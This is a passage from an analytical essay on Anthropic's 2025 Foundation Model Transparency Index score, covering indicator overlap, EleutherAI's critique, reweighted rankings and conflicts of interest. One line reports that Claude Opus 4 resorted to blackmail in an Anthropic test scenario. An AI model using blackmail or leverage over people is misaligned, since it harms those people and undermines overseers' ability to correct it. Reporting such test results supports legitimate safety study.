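Anthropic argued that it should receive the point for basic model properties, or that the team should split the indicator. It said it published most of the information apart from the model's size and architecture. The scorers found only two of the five required facts, the types of input and output. If each fact had been worth a point, Anthropic would have earned two, or three by its own account, and companies that disclosed all five would have increased their lead over it.

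The request was still reasonable, because the index used to work that way. The first two editions split such facts across six indicators, and Anthropic earned three of them in 2024. Under the stricter 2025 rule, the same kind of partial disclosure earned no credit.

Anthropic also called the next indicator, on detailed architecture, "duplicative". Any clear description of the architecture satisfies the previous indicator, while this one requires enough detail for an outsider to build the model. But a company that keeps its architecture secret loses both points for one decision. The percentages that Wan and colleagues published imply that only the five companies that release their weights earned the point for detailed architecture, and that all five also earned the point for basic properties. These companies therefore earned three points together for being open about the model itself.

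The third complaint about overlap concerned the indicator for reproducible tests of safeguards. Anthropic said it has no separate tests for safeguards and repeats its risk tests once they are on, which would make the indicator redundant. The scorers answered that the indicator covers the comparison of results before and after the safeguards are turned on. No company earned the point, so the indicator did not affect the ranking.

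EleutherAI had made the same complaint two years earlier. It listed pairs of questions that were levels of a single answer, such as whether a company tests for unintended harm and whether outsiders can reproduce the test. Using two questions doubles a topic's weight, and EleutherAI criticized the team for not discussing this. In the 2025 edition, the team merged the old indicators on risks, limitations and trustworthiness into one group, but kept separate points for running a test and for making it reproducible.

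### Which facts matter

Anthropic questioned the purpose of four indicators. It wrote that disclosing the sources of its licensed data, or what it pays them, would not necessarily make its development more responsible. It did not see how the number of customers with early access "reflects how responsible we are being". About the most popular outside products built on Claude, it wrote that "it is unclear how this relates to AI safety."

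These comments are partly misplaced, because the index does not claim to measure safety or responsibility. Wan and colleagues want transparency to support corporate governance and competition as well as to reduce harm. Facts about licensing can show whether the people who made the data were paid, and a list of popular products can show who depends on a model. But Anthropic's underlying question of why a particular fact deserves a point is fair. Wan and colleagues mostly answer it by citing earlier research on each topic, and say less about who would use each fact.

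EleutherAI came to the opposite conclusion on the same question. It argued that transparency is only useful as a means to other ends, such as accountability, and that adding up points without asking what each fact is for makes the concept hollow. Researchers usually call a project transparent if it releases its data, model and evaluation methods, but EleutherAI calculated that a project that prioritized these releases could score as low as 30. GPT-4 scored 48 in 2023, although OpenAI had revealed almost nothing about how it built the model. Nathan Lambert (2023), who co-wrote the critique, defined transparency as "openness in good faith" and wrote that the index defined it in a way that suited technology companies.

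The index team replied, in correspondence quoted by EleutherAI, that releasing a model's weights helped with six indicators, including those on access, version numbers and change logs. EleutherAI found that GPT-4, whose weights are secret, had earned five of the six. It added the remaining point to the two for access to training data and concluded that the most basic forms of openness were worth three points out of 100.

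EleutherAI also disputed the facts. The index team had marked BLOOM-Z as not disclosing who owned the computers it was trained on, though this was in the model's research paper, which its documentation linked to. EleutherAI rescored the model at 85, against the official 53. Part of the difference came from errors like this one, and part from questions that EleutherAI considered meaningless for a free research model, such as how users can appeal against a ban. The people who rescored the model had an interest in its reputation, so 85 is not a neutral figure, but the error about computer ownership shows that a web search can miss public information.

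The later editions addressed several of these criticisms:

- **Missed information.** Companies can now write their own reports or correct the team's drafts.
- **Facts held by suppliers.** The 2025 allowance for such facts meets EleutherAI's objection that questions about energy and emissions penalize smaller companies that rent their computers.
- **Watermarks.** EleutherAI feared that asking how to detect a model's text would encourage companies to promote tools that don't work. In 2025 a company can earn the point by saying it has none.
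- **Released code.** Five of the 2025 indicators require a company to release either code or weights, and Anthropic earned none of them.
- **Changes after negotiation.** EleutherAI wanted to know how much scores moved when companies contested them. The 2025 paper gives the average and the largest gain, though not a figure for every company.

Wan and colleagues also thank Lambert, one of the index's sharpest critics, for reviewing the 2025 indicators, though that doesn't mean he endorses the result.

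The founding paper has since passed peer review and was published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* as *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2025). Peer reviewers can check whether the team followed a sound procedure, but which facts a company should disclose is still a matter of judgment.

EleutherAI argued that a company does not become more transparent by writing at length about the harm its model might do, any more than a gun maker does by handing out leaflets on firearm injuries. This argument applies directly to Anthropic, which earns most of its points for risk testing, safeguards and policies. It is a good objection to awarding points for lists of possible harms, but a poor one to awarding them for test results. Outsiders could not have known how often Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's test scenario if the company had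 not published the figure.

### Points without good conduct

Three of Anthropic's points show how far the index goes in separating disclosure from conduct.

Anthropic admitted indirectly that it does not watermark text. It wrote only that watermarking is mostly for images and that the company is following developments.

According to the indicator's notes, a good legal protection policy covers flaws in AI models as well as ordinary software bugs, and does not leave the decision to the company alone. Anthropic's policy meets neither standard, because it excludes model testing and applies only to researchers who act in good faith "in our sole determination". Anthropic still got the point on legal protection, because a company can also earn it by clearly describing which protections are missing.

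The third point was for a policy on reporting security incidents. Anthropic told the scorers that it does not commit to disclosing its own incidents and argued that disclosure would show attackers its weak points. The scorers accepted its policy because it explains how to report a problem and when Anthropic may publish one.

The team intends the index to work this way, and such admissions can be useful. For example, a researcher who wants to probe Claude learns that the legal promise does not cover the work. The admissions also add little to Anthropic's total, since only about four of its 46 points depend on saying that something is absent or excluded, including one for stating that its usage policy is the same in every region. The larger risk is that readers take a point on "safe harbor" to mean that researchers are legally protected.

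EleutherAI expected companies to score well by hiring people to write documents for the checklist. IBM's score of 95 is partly consistent with that, since Wan and colleagues report that almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of the team's sample answers. But IBM also had to supply real figures for its computing power and costs, which the larger companies would not provide.

### The fall from 51 to 46

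Anthropic scored five points lower in 2025 than in 2024, but most of the questions had changed, so the drop does not show that it became less open.

Anthropic's change in score was roughly typical of the nine companies that appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions. Their average fell from 55 to 49, and the median change was also a loss of six points. The average for the whole index fell by 17 points, mainly because the companies in it changed. The five that left had averaged 63 in 2024, while the four that joined averaged 22 in 2025.

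The new edition also differed in who wrote Anthropic's report. In 2025 the seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, compared with 25 for the six that did not. Wan and colleagues give two explanations. First, a company that writes its own report can add facts that no outsider could find, especially about how it built the model. On 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports scored. Second, secretive companies are less likely to write a report.

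To separate the two, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that a company can satisfy only by publishing something anyone can find, such as a change log or the model's weights. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of the six points, and the others averaged 3.5. The companies without reports thus scored about three-quarters as high as the others on public material, but less than half as high overall. This suggests that secretive companies' refusal to take part explains some of the gap, and the reporting method explains much of the rest. The test is weak, however, because it uses only six indicators and every company earned two of them. Anthropic earned four of the six, which places it between the two groups' averages.

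Anthropic's comments give a better idea of how many points it lost because of the method. On about 40 of the 54 indicators it missed, the company told the scorers that it would not or could not provide the missing information, so writing its own report would not have changed those scores. A report could have added about 14 points at most, and probably fewer, since no company earned two of the remaining indicators. Even half of that would have raised Anthropic's score above 51. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic's staff engaged with them extensively, and that they can't tell whether the company put more or less effort into transparency than the year before.

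Anthropic does seem to have disclosed less about some aspects of its training. It earned three of the four points on training methods in both earlier editions, but none of the three available in 2025. The scorers noted that Anthropic had described its training stages in older publications, but had not made clear whether the descriptions applied to Claude 4. They said much the same about its instructions to data workers, for which it had earned a point in 2023. Anthropic had stopped publishing this information for its new models, but had not necessarily removed anything it had already published.

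Anthropic disclosed more in other areas. After the 2024 edition, it published an analysis of a million conversations with Claude, followed by the Anthropic Economic Index. The five-point fall reflects these changes as well as the new questions and reporting method, so it can't be read as a trend.

### Equal weights

EleutherAI objected that the team's choice of questions determines how much each topic counts. It also suspected that the team chose 100 questions for ten companies partly because the results fit neatly into a grid.

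The table reweights the 2025 results in two ways to test the effect on Anthropic. One removes the upstream indicators, and the other gives equal weight to each of the 15 largest topics. Some figures are ranges because Wan and colleagues did not publish percentages for the smallest topics.

| Company | Official score | Points without upstream (of 66) | Average of the 15 largest topics |
|---|---|---|---|
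| IBM | 95 | 61 | 93% |
| Writer | 72 | 47–49 | 69% |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 47–48 | 64% |
| **Anthropic** | **46** | **43** | **52%** |
| Google | 41 | 31–33 | 40% |
| Amazon | 39 | 32–35 | 42% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 34 | 38% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 20 | 33% |
| Meta | 31 | 24 | 37% |

Anthropic comes fourth every time, but without the upstream indicators it is four or five points behind AI21 Labs instead of 20, and at least eight points ahead of the fifth-place company.

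Giving more weight to the upstream indicators, which cover how companies build their models, would instead lower Anthropic's rank. If only those indicators counted, Anthropic would come ninth of the thirteen companies, behind Alibaba and Meta and much lower than its rank in the index. It is close to the leaders on the indicators that cover testing and use.

### Independence

The index team declared its members' ties to technology companies as well as its institute's partnerships with Google and IBM. Percy Liang, a senior author, co-founded Together AI, which sells computing services for AI, and consulted for Microsoft until May 2023. Sayash Kapoor worked at Meta until December 2020, and Shayne Longpre interned at Google in 2022 and 2024. Wan and colleagues say that the institute's industry ties did not affect the scores.

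The results show no obvious favoritism. Google lost six points between 2024 and 2025 and finished behind Anthropic, while Meta lost 29. IBM, a partner, came first by a wide margin, which might look suspicious, but the team published IBM's answers and its own reasons for each point, so anyone can check them.

The team's search agent is another possible conflict of interest, since it ran on Anthropic's Claude 4. A biased agent could have helped Anthropic or hurt competitors such as xAI and DeepSeek. The published counts show no sign of this. The agent found extra information on 13 indicators for Anthropic, exactly the average for the six companies it covered, and missed information on nine, one more than average. It found the most for Mistral, a competitor, at 17 indicators. The team's checks also limited what a biased agent could have done.
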